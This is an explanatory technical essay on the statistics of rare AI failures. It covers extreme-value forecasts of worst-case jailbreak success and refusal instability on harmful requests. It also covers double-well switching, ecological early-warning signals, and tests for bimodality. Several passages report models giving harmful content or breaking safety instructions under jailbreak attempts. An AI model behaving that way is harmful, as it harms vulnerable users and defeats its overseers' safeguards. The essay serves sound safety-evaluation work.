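For example, the line from a test of 1,000 prompts might put one prompt in 100 above a rate of 0.1% and one in 1,000 above 1%. −log p then falls by a factor of 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, −log p falls by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast for the worst rate is therefore 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

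The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen rate. Combined with the measured rates of ordinary prompts, it also gives the chance of at least one failure if users send each of n prompts once. That chance can be high even when no single prompt has a high rate.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many draws follows one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, the logarithm of S is nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose this type by analogy with the scaling laws of model training and because it fitted their data. They did not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

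Tests of the method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst rate among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a log-normal model of the same data. The rates ranged over tens of orders of magnitude because most of the tests tracked the probability of one exact sentence. Overall, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

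Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst rate 34% of the time, while the log-normal model did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling complete answers and searching them for a telltale keyword. When the worst rate passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast had predicted this 75% of the time.

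The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so it is sensitive to noise in them. In a test of 1,000 prompts, model B would have about 40 bad prompts, all with a true rate of 50%. With 100 samples per prompt, the ten highest estimates would range from about 54% to 61% by chance alone. A line fitted to them would forecast a worst rate of about 78% among a million prompts, although the true worst rate is still 50%.

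### Whose law is it?

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage represents future usage for many risks, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. They did not test such shifts, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts worst cases for 7,725 prompts (25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests), after a random split into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment. A random split satisfies the assumption by design, and it can put paraphrases of the same request on both sides. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) also splits tasks at random, but uses the split to train agents whose worst cases are easier to forecast.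 *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead requires the evaluator to specify the prompt distribution, so that it is at least clear which distribution the resulting probability refers to.

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri object that every point on the fitted line is a different prompt, so the law may describe how harmfulness varies within a set of prompts more than the distribution of a model's outputs in any one situation. They regard this as a different problem from their own, which is to estimate a tiny failure rate for one fixed prompt.

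The objection seems right, and an experiment by Jones and colleagues supports it. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku write attack prompts against the same target. In one example, the worst rate was higher for Sonnet's prompts and also grew faster with the number of prompts. Because the target was the same, the difference in slope came from the prompt writer. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted α and β are specific to a particular set of requests under a particular attack. The forecasts can still help a developer whose incoming prompts stay similar. But to find out whether a new model has a worse tail than the old one, a developer has to test both on the same prompts.

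### Refusals that flip

Larsen's study of harmful requests, first released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, illustrates these differences. Larsen sampled each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A grader labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

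The 20 responses came from separate runs, so they have no meaningful order and cannot show a model switching back and forth, although Larsen writes that models "waver" on borderline requests. Flips can occur even when the compliance rate is constant. For example, a request with a fixed 10% chance of compliance gets mixed labels in 88% of sets of 20 samples. More samples also produce more flips, so figures from studies with different designs are not comparable.

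A single refusal rate for all requests fits the data very poorly. In an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 83% of responses were refusals. If every request had had that same chance of refusal, only about 2.5% of requests would have received the same label on all 20 responses, but 68% did.

The unstable requests, which Larsen defined as those where fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, were also concentrated by topic. They made up 89% of 112 copyright requests and none of 15 self-harm requests. Most requests drew firm refusals, and the rest had a range of compliance rates. This distribution looks more like a peak at zero with a long tail than like the two clean groups of model B.

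As expected, the average share of requests with mixed labels from five seeds rose with temperature across the four models, from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of the flips came from the grader, which gave mixed labels to identical texts, and some came from the choice of labels. With only two labels, the average flip rate over all 20 samples fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal.

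Larsen found that, within each model, requests with higher compliance rates were less stable, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Stability means the share of responses with the most common label, so a request that the model always refuses scores 100%, and one that it answers 10% of the time can score at most 90%. When most requests draw mainly refusals, much of the correlation therefore follows from the definition of stability.

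### Training runs that differ by chance

The random seed of a training run sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied how much the seed affects abilities that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and one of runs that had not.

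As the models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high. At that point, the share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs changed only gradually. Suppose, for example, that failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%. If the share of successful runs rises from 45% to 55%, the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%, while the average over all runs rises only from 43% to 52%. A researcher who trains one model at each of the two sizes has a 30% chance of seeing the score rise from 5% to 90% and a 20% chance of seeing it fall from 90% to 5%.

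Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error and still found two clusters. They also found one truly abrupt change, at a minimum size below which no run learned the skill. The cluster of successful runs appeared all at once at that minimum, which was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

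Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomised its final layers 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all copies scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one that never learned the answer format and one that scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. The distribution of ordinary training loss across copies had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the split.

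These experiments measured abilities, not misbehaviour, and the models were small or only partly retrained. But they show that one recipe can produce two kinds of model, and that each model stays the same kind after training. The design effect applies here too, because a million responses from one training run are still a single draw of the seed. If 4% of runs produced a faulty model, ten complete training runs would include no faulty model 66% of the time. Developers usually have only one training run each of a new model and its predecessor, so a sudden change in the failure rate between them may come from the seed instead of the recipe.

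## Switching between alternative states

Fixed differences cannot explain why a model handles a request safely early in a run, fails on the same request later and then recovers. Switching can explain this because the model's state can change during a run, whereas model C's state stayed the same throughout each run.

The best argument for this view is that everything a language model writes becomes part of its input, even though its weights stay fixed as it generates text. One bad response can therefore make the next more likely to be bad, and a run of good responses can make a bad one less likely. Such feedback can keep a system in either of two states until chance or a user moves it to the other.

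Models with the same average failure rate can have bad spells of very different lengths. A model that fails only during bad spells, and then half the time, has an average failure rate of 2% whether it has a spell of 10 responses in every 250 or one of 100 in every 2,500.

### A particle in a double well

The standard mathematical picture of switching is a particle in a landscape with two valleys. Its position z changes according to

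dz = −U′(z) dt + σ dW.

U is the potential, a curve whose valleys are the states and whose hills are the barriers between them. The first term moves the particle downhill. The second adds a random push with standard deviation σ√dt over a short time dt. Without noise the particle would settle in the nearest valley and stay there. The random pushes usually leave it near the bottom of a valley, but occasionally enough of them in the same direction carry it over the hill.

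In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived an approximation for the mean dwell time in a valley:

τ ≈ [2π / √(U″(a) |U″(b)|)] exp(2ΔU/σ²).

Here a is the bottom of the valley, b is the top of the hill, ΔU is the difference in height between them, and U″ measures how sharply the curve bends.

For U = z⁴ − 2z² with σ = 1.5, the valleys are at z = −1 and z = 1, where U = −1, and the hilltop is at z = 0, where U = 0, so ΔU = 1. The second derivative is 12z² − 4, which is 8 in the valleys and −4 at the hilltop. The first factor is 2π/√32 = 1.11 and the exponential is exp(2/2.25) = 2.43, so the mean dwell time is about 2.7 time units.

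This figure is approximate because the formula assumes a barrier several times as high as σ²/2, and here it is only 0.89 times as high. Exact integration gives a mean of 3.1 time units for the trip from the bottom of one valley to the bottom of the other. The switching time also depends on what counts as a switch, because the barrier is so low that the particle can cross the hilltop many times before it settles on one side. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) simulated a similar double well, releasing 400 particles at each noise level. Their escape rates gave an estimated barrier of 0.23, close to the true value of 0.25.

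The exponential makes dwell times very sensitive to noise. In the worked example, halving σ to 0.75 raises the mean dwell time from 2.7 to about 39, and lowering it further to 0.5 raises the dwell time to about 3,300. So a modest change in conditions can make a system that never seems to switch start switching often.

The valleys can differ in depth. If they are equally wide, the system spends exp(2δ/σ²) times as long in the deeper one, where δ is the difference in depth. A system that spends 96% of its time in the good state and 4% in the bad one has a ratio of 24, so δ is about 1.6σ².

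### Flickering and critical slowing down

Ecologists study switching because some ecosystems seem to have two stable states. A lake can be clear and poor in nutrients, or eutrophic, meaning rich in nutrients and usually murky with algae. As more phosphorus flows in, the clear state becomes less stable and finally disappears, and the lake moves to the eutrophic state for good. Researchers have proposed two kinds of warning signs that precede such a transition.

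Critical slowing down occurs when a valley flattens and the pull back to its bottom weakens. Near the bottom, where the potential has curvature k, the variance of z is σ²/(2k), and the correlation between successive measurements taken a time Δt apart (the lag-1 autocorrelation) is exp(−kΔt). If k falls from 2 to 0.5, the variance quadruples, and the autocorrelation at Δt = 1 rises from 0.14 to 0.61. Both increases occur while the system is still in its original valley.

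Flickering occurs when noise is strong enough to push the system into the other stable state and back while both states still exist. According to *Flickering as an early warning signal* (Dakos, van Nes and Scheffer, 2013), this may be the more common case outside the laboratory, where strong disturbances can move a system long before its current state disappears. The distribution of recorded values then has two peaks, as *Noise-induced Regime Shifts* (2012) describes. Flickering is direct evidence of a second state because the system visits it, whereas slowing down shows only that the present state is becoming less stable.

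### Lake Erhai and a simulated lake

The best-known field example is Lake Erhai in China. Wang, Dearing and colleagues (2012), in *Flickering gives early warning signals of a critical transition to a eutrophic lake state*, combined a mathematical model with records from the lake and its surroundings, including diatoms (single-celled algae whose shells accumulate in the sediment). In both the records and the model, variance began to rise, and autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) began to fall, 10 to 30 years before the lake became eutrophic. Critical slowing down should raise autocorrelation, so the team attributed the pattern to flickering.

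Dakos and colleagues simulated a lake whose phosphorus concentration P follows

dP = [α − sP + rP⁸/(P⁸ + 1)] dt + σP dW.

The input rate is α, the loss rate is s, and the third term describes phosphorus that returns from the sediment once its concentration is high. Each of the three scenarios had 200 runs of 2,000 time steps. In the first, α rose from 0.25 to 0.75 with weak noise (σ = 0.05), which produced slowing down. In the second, α rose in the same way with strong noise (σ = 0.25), and the lake began to flicker after about 800 steps. In the third, α stayed constant while σ rose from 0.05 to 0.5.

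In the second scenario, only the standard deviation rose clearly before flickering began. Once it began, standard deviation, autocorrelation and skewness all rose steeply, then fell after the low-phosphorus state had vanished. These patterns appeared across 200 runs, but autocorrelation and skewness in a single run were too erratic for the researchers to learn much from them. They learned more by reconstructing the potential from the data, which a later section covers.

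Flickering therefore lowered autocorrelation in Lake Erhai but raised it in the simulated lake, probably because of sampling resolution. When the interval between measurements is short compared with the time the lake stays in one state, neighbouring measurements usually fall within the same stay and resemble each other. When the interval is long, the lake may switch several times between measurements.

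Whether flickering raises or lowers the correlation between neighbouring measurements depends as much on the sampling interval as on the lake. Suppose this correlation is 0.4 before flickering starts, and flickering then adds an independent component with four times the original variance. If the measurements are close enough together for that component to have a correlation of 0.9, the overall correlation rises to (0.4 + 4 × 0.9)/5 = 0.80. If they are so far apart that its correlation is zero, the overall correlation falls to 0.4/5 = 0.08. An evaluator who looked at only every twentieth response of a language model could likewise see the correlation fall instead of rise.

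Rising variance with falling autocorrelation is also weak evidence of flickering, since a growing random error in each measurement produces the same pattern. Carstensen, Telford and Birks (2013), in *Diatom flickering prior to regime shift*, argued that the Erhai result may owe more to data processing than to the diatoms. They accepted that flickering might precede shifts in some sediment records but doubted that it did so in this one. The original team responded in the same issue of *Nature* with *Wang et al. reply* (2013), and Erhai is best treated as a disputed example. Processing can create the same pattern of rising variance and falling autocorrelation. Deeper sediment is usually more compressed, so samples from it lie further apart in time. If a researcher fills the gaps by interpolation, the older part of the record becomes artificially smooth, which produces both trends towards the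 present.

### The record as a warning

Flickering does not by itself imply that a lasting change is near. The particle in the worked example switches about every three time units and will keep doing so, because its potential never changes. In the third scenario of Dakos and colleagues, the indicators rose although α stayed constant and the lake was no closer to the point where one state disappears. Noise alone can also cause a shift. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) distinguishes such shifts from those that follow critical slowing down, and describes a continuing debate over whether any statistical signal can predict them.

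In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) trained a neural network to recognise flickering. They used 2,000 simulated series in which a system drifted towards its tipping point under strong noise and 2,000 in which it stayed far from that point. They then tested the network on six other simulated systems, with 300 runs of each kind per system. They made the comparison runs difficult by increasing and then reducing the noise during the middle third of the record, so the variance rose although the system was not approaching a transition.

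In most of the six systems, variance separated the two kinds of run no better than chance, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The network scored much higher on all six. It also detected flickering before the transition in three real records: the body temperatures of two dormice about to hibernate, and a sediment record of the end of a humid period in Africa. It missed flickering in two other dormouse records. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked temperature spikes spaced like those in the two missed records.

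These results show that a network can distinguish switching from a mere rise in variance. They are weaker evidence that switching predicts a lasting change, because all the simulated systems that flickered were on their way to a transition, and the researchers chose real records in which a transition was known to have happened. The false-alarm rate among systems that flicker but never tip is therefore unknown. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues also acknowledge that some transitions come without flickering, and their method would give no warning of those.

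Field tests of the wider family of warning signals have been discouraging. Gsell and colleagues (2016) tested four common indicators on long records from five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, persistent changes. Some warnings appeared years in advance, but the indicators varied in reliability and often disagreed. Using them also required knowing what was driving each ecosystem. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data.

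*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reported a similar result for honey bees. Mathematical models of a colony implied that slowing down should precede collapse, but detecting it took longer and denser records than beekeepers usually have. The expected trends appeared in real hives but did little to separate colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature was a slightly better predictor, though still a modest one. The study did not test flickering, so it doesn't refute flickering as a warning. It does show that a signal can exist in theory and be measurable in practice, yet predict very little. In language model monitoring, the counterpart of average temperature is the ordinary failure rate, and any more elaborate signal should have to outperform it.

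### Loops that a language model enters and leaves

The clearest evidence of repeated switching in a language model comes from repetition loops, a harmless fault. At low temperatures, models sometimes repeat a phrase or sentence over and over. Farid had GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, continue one prompt at temperature 0.55. Although the operator changed nothing during the run, the text entered two loops, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens and left both.

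The double-well picture fits these loops closely. At each step of a loop, the token that continues it has the highest score, and an exit requires the software to draw a token with a lower one. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the top score and a rival's during one cycle, and m the number of exits with that gap. The sampling formula from the opening section then gives, at low temperature,

probability of leaving per cycle ≈ m exp(−Δ/T).

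This has the same form as the exponential in Kramers' formula, with Δ as the barrier and T in place of σ²/2. With one exit and a gap of 3, the model leaves after an average of about 20 cycles at T = 1 and about 400 at T = 0.5. For twelve GPT-2 loops, Farid plotted the logarithm of the escape probability against 1/T and found straight lines at low temperature, with slopes 1.05 to 1.12 times the measured gaps.

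Unlike an ordinary valley, a loop deepens while the model is in it, because every repetition adds the same text to the context and makes another repetition more likely. In Farid's measurements, the gap grew for some cycles and then levelled off. If the gap is constant, the model is certain to escape eventually, but escaping can take longer than the response lasts. Farid also tried three methods of getting GPT-2 out of its loops. They removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid's explanation is that the methods act on the random draw, but the context keeps the model in the loop.

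These loops show that a language model with fixed weights can enter and leave persistent states by chance. Each loop is a stretch of repeated text that lasts for a number of tokens within one response. Whether deception or unsafe compliance comes and goes in the same way over many responses needs to be tested separately.

### Tipping within a response

Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, argue that harmful output follows a tipping rule. In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025), they derived the rule for a single attention head, the component of a language model that determines how much weight each earlier token receives. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) extends the rule to whole models.

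In the extended version, B and D are vectors that represent desirable and undesirable content. Each is the average of a model's internal activity over six sample phrases. C is the corresponding average for the conversation so far. The dot product of two vectors is larger the more closely they align. If C·D exceeds C·B, the rule predicts undesirable output at once. Otherwise the model begins with desirable output, and whether it tips later depends on B. If B·D exceeds B·B, each desirable sentence moves the conversation closer to D, and the output tips after about

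n* = [C·(D − B) / B·(B − D)] exp(B·(C − B))

sentences or phrases. If B·D is smaller than B·B, it never tips. Unlike escape from a double well, this process needs no noise and can occur at temperature 0.

Johnson and Huo tested the rule on seven open models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three prompts such as "Is the Earth flat?". It correctly predicted whether undesirable output would come at once or later in 19 of 21 cases. They compared this with the 50% expected from coin tosses, but if one answer was much more common, always guessing it would also beat 50%. The 21 cases are also not independent, because several of the models belong to the same family and all received the same three prompts. The test recorded only the first undesirable token in each response, so it covers a single change and does not show whether the model later returned to desirable output.

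A second test used 50 versions of one transformer block, a basic unit of a language model, with randomly drawn weights. All 50 produced undesirable tokens within 12 steps, and 40 did so at the fifth step. This supports the claim that the mechanism also operates in a more realistic architecture, but the test again covers only one change per response.

Their temperature experiments come closer to showing repeated switching. They generated text from a flat-Earth prompt at a range of temperatures, grouped sentences with similar wording and classified how the text moved between groups. As temperature rose, Pythia-12B went from frozen to intermittent to complex to noisy behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B showed no steady progression. It was intermittent at temperatures of about 0.1 and 0.7 but frozen at 0.3 and 0.4. Intermittent text does move back and forth between groups, but the groups reflect similar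 wording, so a switch between them need not be a switch between good and bad behaviour. The experiments used only one prompt per model, so the irregular order for Llama could be partly due to chance.

For commercial systems, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) relies on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center sent each of 60 high-risk prompts to ChatGPT-4o 20 times and found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses. The rate was 44% for self-harm and 66% for eating disorders, and the same prompt could produce both harmful and harmless answers. The paper presents these results as consistent with tipping, in which prompts near the boundary tip at random. They are equally expected under the fixed-differences view, which allows each prompt its own constant rate. The paper's more distinctive evidence is that responses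 grew more severe once they had turned harmful, which fits self-reinforcement but is still movement in one direction.

### Persistence over a conversation

The largest data set in this work consists of 207,443 chatbot responses from 3,278 conversations with 19 people who reported psychological harm. Eleven months before Stanford researchers released the data, Johnson and Huo had published their prediction that undesirable states would persist, which counts in the prediction's favour. The strongest predictor of an undesirable response was the share of earlier content in the conversation that was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7). An undesirable user message just before the response also predicted one (odds ratio 2.7), but the length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

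The first of these results is limited evidence for states, because it could also arise if some conversations simply had a higher constant rate of undesirable content than others. Both the earlier and later responses in those conversations would then contain more of it. Johnson and Huo ran a better test by shuffling the labels within each conversation, which preserves its overall rate and destroys only the order. The lag-1 autocorrelation was 0.090 in the real data and averaged −0.067 in 100 shuffled versions, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Undesirable responses therefore cluster in time far more than chance would produce, and constant differences between conversations cannot explain this clustering.

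Changes of subject could produce this autocorrelation. If a user discusses a delusion for twenty messages and then asks for a recipe, the chatbot's bad responses will cluster even if its rate of bad responses is constant for each subject. Autocorrelation also doesn't measure how many switches occurred. A conversation with 50 good responses followed by 50 bad ones has a high autocorrelation but only one switch. The data support persistence, but they don't show how often the chatbots switched or whether the cause was the chatbots or their users.

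One exploratory experiment followed individual conversations through a change. It recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B in 26 long dialogues, 14 with an instruction never to use contractions and 12 with attempts to break the model's safety rules. The model violated its instructions in 21 of them. In 20 of those 21, the change looked abrupt, most often around the tenth turn, and no rise in variance preceded it.

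No rise would be expected if chance or a user's message had pushed the model over a barrier that stayed the same height. But the experiment measured only every five turns, from turn 5 to turn 30. A decline spread over four turns would look like a single step, and a dialogue that changed at turn 10 has only one earlier measurement, too few to estimate a trend in variance. The experiment identified one break per dialogue and no returns to compliance, so it is evidence of a single change and not of flickering.

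## Whether a distribution has two modes

Few records of language models are long enough to show a model leaving a state and returning to it. Evaluators more often have one number for each prompt or run, such as its failure rate, and can check whether these numbers form one peak or two. This is where the four views' predictions first differ. Under the single-rate view, the estimated rates scatter around one value and form one peak. Fixed differences can produce one peak or two, and so can switching. If a model stays in each state for most of a run, runs have either high or low rates. If it switches every few responses, each run averages over both states and the peaks merge. A faulty grader can create a peak or hide one.

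A second peak is evidence against a single rate, but it does not identify the cause. The opening section's method of counting doubles can reject a single rate with less data. Tests for modes go further and check whether the differences fall into groups. They assume independent observations, so each observation should be a separate prompt or run, not one of several successive responses in the same run.

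### The dip test

The most widely used test comes from Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It measures the distance between a sample and the nearest distribution with one peak. Let F_n(x) be the share of observations at or below x. The dip is

D = min_G max_x | F_n(x) − G(x) |,

where G ranges over all cumulative distributions with one peak. Such a curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. A second peak makes F_n steepen again, and no G can follow it closely there.

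The calculation has four steps.

1. Sort the observations and draw F_n.
2. Draw the highest convex curve that stays below F_n and the lowest concave curve that stays above it. Use them to narrow the interval that could contain the peak, and repeat until the interval stops shrinking.
3. Take half the largest remaining gap between F_n and these curves as the dip.
4. Draw many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. The p-value is the share of them with a dip at least as large.

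The Hartigans chose the uniform distribution because its density is flat, so small chance variations easily produce a second peak. In Mächler's *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*, a sample of 63 with a dip of 0.060 has a p-value of 0.087, which is too high to reject a single peak. Waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser give a p-value of about 0.002.

For 200 observations, the dip must exceed 0.037 to be significant at the 5% level, and this critical value shrinks roughly as 0.52/√n. A small second group can produce only a small dip. If the main group has one peak and the second group makes up a share q of the population, the dip cannot exceed q/2, however far apart the groups are. Model B's bad prompts make up 4% of the total, so its dip is at most 0.02, which would need at least 680 prompts to be significant. With 50 samples per prompt, the spread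 of the bad group lowers the dip to about 0.011. A histogram of 1,000 prompts would show an obvious second peak, but the test would usually miss it because the critical value at that sample size is 0.017. Detecting the second peak with the test would take roughly 2,000 prompts.

### Smoothing and excess mass

Silverman's bandwidth test, from 1981, uses a smoothed histogram. A kernel density estimate places a small normal curve K of width h on each observation and averages them:

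f_h(x) = (1/nh) Σ K((x − X_i)/h).

A small h produces many bumps and a large h only one. With normal curves, the number of peaks never rises as h grows, so there is a smallest width at which a single peak remains. This is the critical bandwidth, h₁. If half the prompts have a measured rate of exactly 0.2 and half a rate of 0.4, h₁ is 0.1. The larger h₁ is, the more smoothing it takes to remove the second peak. The test judges its size by simulation:

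1. Pick n observations at random, with replacement, and add normal noise with standard deviation h₁ to each.
2. Divide the results by √(1 + h₁²/s²), where s² is the sample variance, so that the noise does not inflate the spread.
3. Find the critical bandwidth of this new sample.
4. Repeat several hundred times. The p-value is the share of new samples whose critical bandwidth exceeds h₁.

The excess-mass test, which Müller and Sawitzki introduced in 1991, looks for intervals where the data are concentrated. For a given density λ, the excess mass of an interval is the proportion of observations in it minus λ times its length. For each λ, the test finds the single interval with the largest excess mass and the pair of separate intervals with the largest total excess mass, then takes the difference between the two values. It uses the λ that makes this difference largest.

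Suppose half the prompts have rates spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.5 and 0.6. At λ = 1, the best pair of intervals covers the two groups and has an excess mass of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A single interval has an excess mass of 0.4 whether it covers one group (0.5 − 0.1) or everything from 0 to 0.6 (1 − 0.6). The difference is 0.4, and no other λ gives a larger one. The dip of this distribution is 0.2. Cheng and Hall, in *Calibrating the excess mass and dip tests of modality* (1998), note that the excess-mass statistic is always twice the dip, so the two tests are equivalent for a single variable.

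Cheng and Hall's main concern was calibration. For smooth distributions with one peak, the dip shrinks faster with sample size than it does for the uniform distribution. Comparison with uniform samples therefore makes false alarms ever rarer, at the cost of missing real second peaks. They showed that in large samples the statistic depends on the shape of a one-peaked density f only through

d = |f″(x₀)| / f(x₀)³,

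where x₀ is the position of the peak. Their method estimates d from the data, chooses a simple distribution with the same d, and draws the comparison samples from that. The normal distribution has d = 2π. For smaller values they use a beta distribution, and for larger ones a rescaled Student t distribution.

In their simulations with 200 normal observations and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the calibrated test gave false alarms 4.8% of the time and the bandwidth test 1.2%. On a standard data set, the silica content of 22 meteorites, the calibrated test rejected a single peak at the 3% level and the bandwidth test only at 8%. The bandwidth test did better in some cases where the second peak was clearly visible but contained little excess mass.

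In *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (2016), Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal compared six tests on 25 distributions. With 1,000 observations from one-peaked distributions and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the original dip test gave false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. Their own test draws its comparison samples from a smoothed version of the data with a chosen number of peaks, so it can also test two peaks against three or more. Its false-alarm rate was close to nominal in most cases. None of the three best-calibrated tests was consistently the most powerful. Their software package, described in *multimode* (2018), includes all six tests.

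These calibrations assume a smooth, rounded peak. If a model never fails on most prompts, the distribution of its failure rates has a spike at exactly zero, and an evaluator cannot rely on the corrected false-alarm rates in that case.

### The bimodality coefficient

A much simpler measure needs only the sample size n, the skewness g and the excess kurtosis k, which measures the weight of the tails relative to a normal distribution:

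BC = (g² + 1) / [k + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3))].

In large samples the denominator is the ordinary kurtosis, k + 3. Two well-separated groups of similar size have low kurtosis and so a high coefficient. The usual threshold is 5/9 (about 0.556), the value for a uniform distribution, which has skewness 0 and kurtosis 1.8.

Skewness also raises the coefficient, even when a distribution has only one peak. The exponential distribution, which falls steadily from a peak at zero, has a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so its coefficient is (4 + 1)/9, exactly at the threshold. Failure rates across prompts often have a similar shape, and a slightly heavier tail is enough to push the coefficient above the threshold.

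Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, constructed a skewed sample with one peak that has a higher bimodality coefficient (0.73) than a similar sample with two peaks (0.67). They point out that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test. They recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test and examining the data when the two disagree. In *Major depressive disorder as a nonlinear dynamic system*, the symptom records of 66% of 178 patients scored above 0.55. Skewed records scored high as well as two-peaked ones, so the 66% is not an estimate of how many patients moved between two states.

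### One component or two

Another approach fits the data twice, once with a single normal distribution and once with a mixture of two. The mixture has five parameters (two means, two standard deviations and a weight) instead of two, and it always fits at least as well. The likelihood-ratio statistic measures the improvement:

LR = 2(log L₂ − log L₁),

where L₁ and L₂ are the highest likelihoods that each model can reach. For most pairs of nested models, LR approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when the simpler model is true, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter.

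The chi-squared result fails for mixtures. It requires one true setting of the larger model, away from the edge of the permitted range, with a likelihood that falls off smoothly around it. But a single normal distribution corresponds to many settings of the larger model. If the second component has a weight of zero, its mean and standard deviation can take any value, and if the two components are identical, the weight can take any value. The fitting procedure can place the spare component on whichever chance cluster in the data most increases the likelihood. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that, with no limit on the second mean, LR grows without bound as the sample grows.

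A mixture fit can also break down when hundreds of prompts have a measured failure rate of exactly zero, because a component centred on zero can keep narrowing and increase the likelihood without limit.

A parametric bootstrap avoids the chi-squared assumption. The evaluator fits the one-component model, simulates many data sets from it, fits both the one- and two-component models to each, and counts how often the simulated likelihood ratio is at least as large as the real one. For failure counts, binomial components are better than normal ones, or the evaluator can compare one beta-binomial distribution with a mixture of two. These models account for the number of samples per prompt and can handle zero counts.

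Even a correct test of this kind rules out only one particular single-peaked shape. Two normal curves often fit a single skewed peak better than one normal curve does. *The Bimodality Index* reports almost no false positives from mixture fits with at least 200 observations, but its simulated data were normal, and real data give more alarms. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied several measures to 22,283 genes. The mixture-based index exceeded its recommended cutoff for 1,596 of them, while the dip test rejected a single peak for 8. The result also shows how cautious the dip test is, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have flagged about 1,100 genes if every gene had one peak.

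### When two groups make one peak

A mixture of two groups can have a single peak. For two equally common normal groups with standard deviation 1 and means at −a and a, the second derivative of the combined density at the midpoint has the same sign as a² − 1. The midpoint is therefore the top of a single peak if a is below 1 and the bottom of a valley if a is above 1. These groups produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

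Groups of unequal size need a larger gap between their means to produce two peaks. *Performance of Modality Tests on the Existence of Bimodality*, by Shah, Akbar and Nawaz, gives the exact conditions, which Robertson and Fryer derived in 1969. If the means are within twice the smaller standard deviation of each other, there is one peak whatever the groups' relative sizes. If the groups have equal spreads and their means are three standard deviations apart, the smaller group has to make up at least 19% of the data to produce a second peak. With equal spreads, a group of 4%, like model B's bad prompts, would need a gap of about 3.7 standard deviations.

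A single peak is weak evidence against two states, since the states may overlap. Mixture models can still detect overlapping states, but only by relying on an assumed shape for each state's distribution.

### How often the tests are right

Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, compared the dip test, the bimodality coefficient and mixture modelling with Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a fixed penalty for each parameter. They simulated 1,760 settings ten times each, with 250 to 2,000 observations. The second group made up 0% to 50% of the data and lay one to eight standard deviations from the first. Some settings also had strong skew.

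When there was only one group, the dip test never found two. The AIC comparison wrongly found two 81% of the time, partly because of skew and partly because some two-component fits had not converged. The coefficient's false-alarm rate was 21% according to the article's text and 14% according to its table. When there were two groups, the dip test detected them in about 60% of cases, the coefficient in about 65% and AIC in about 95%.

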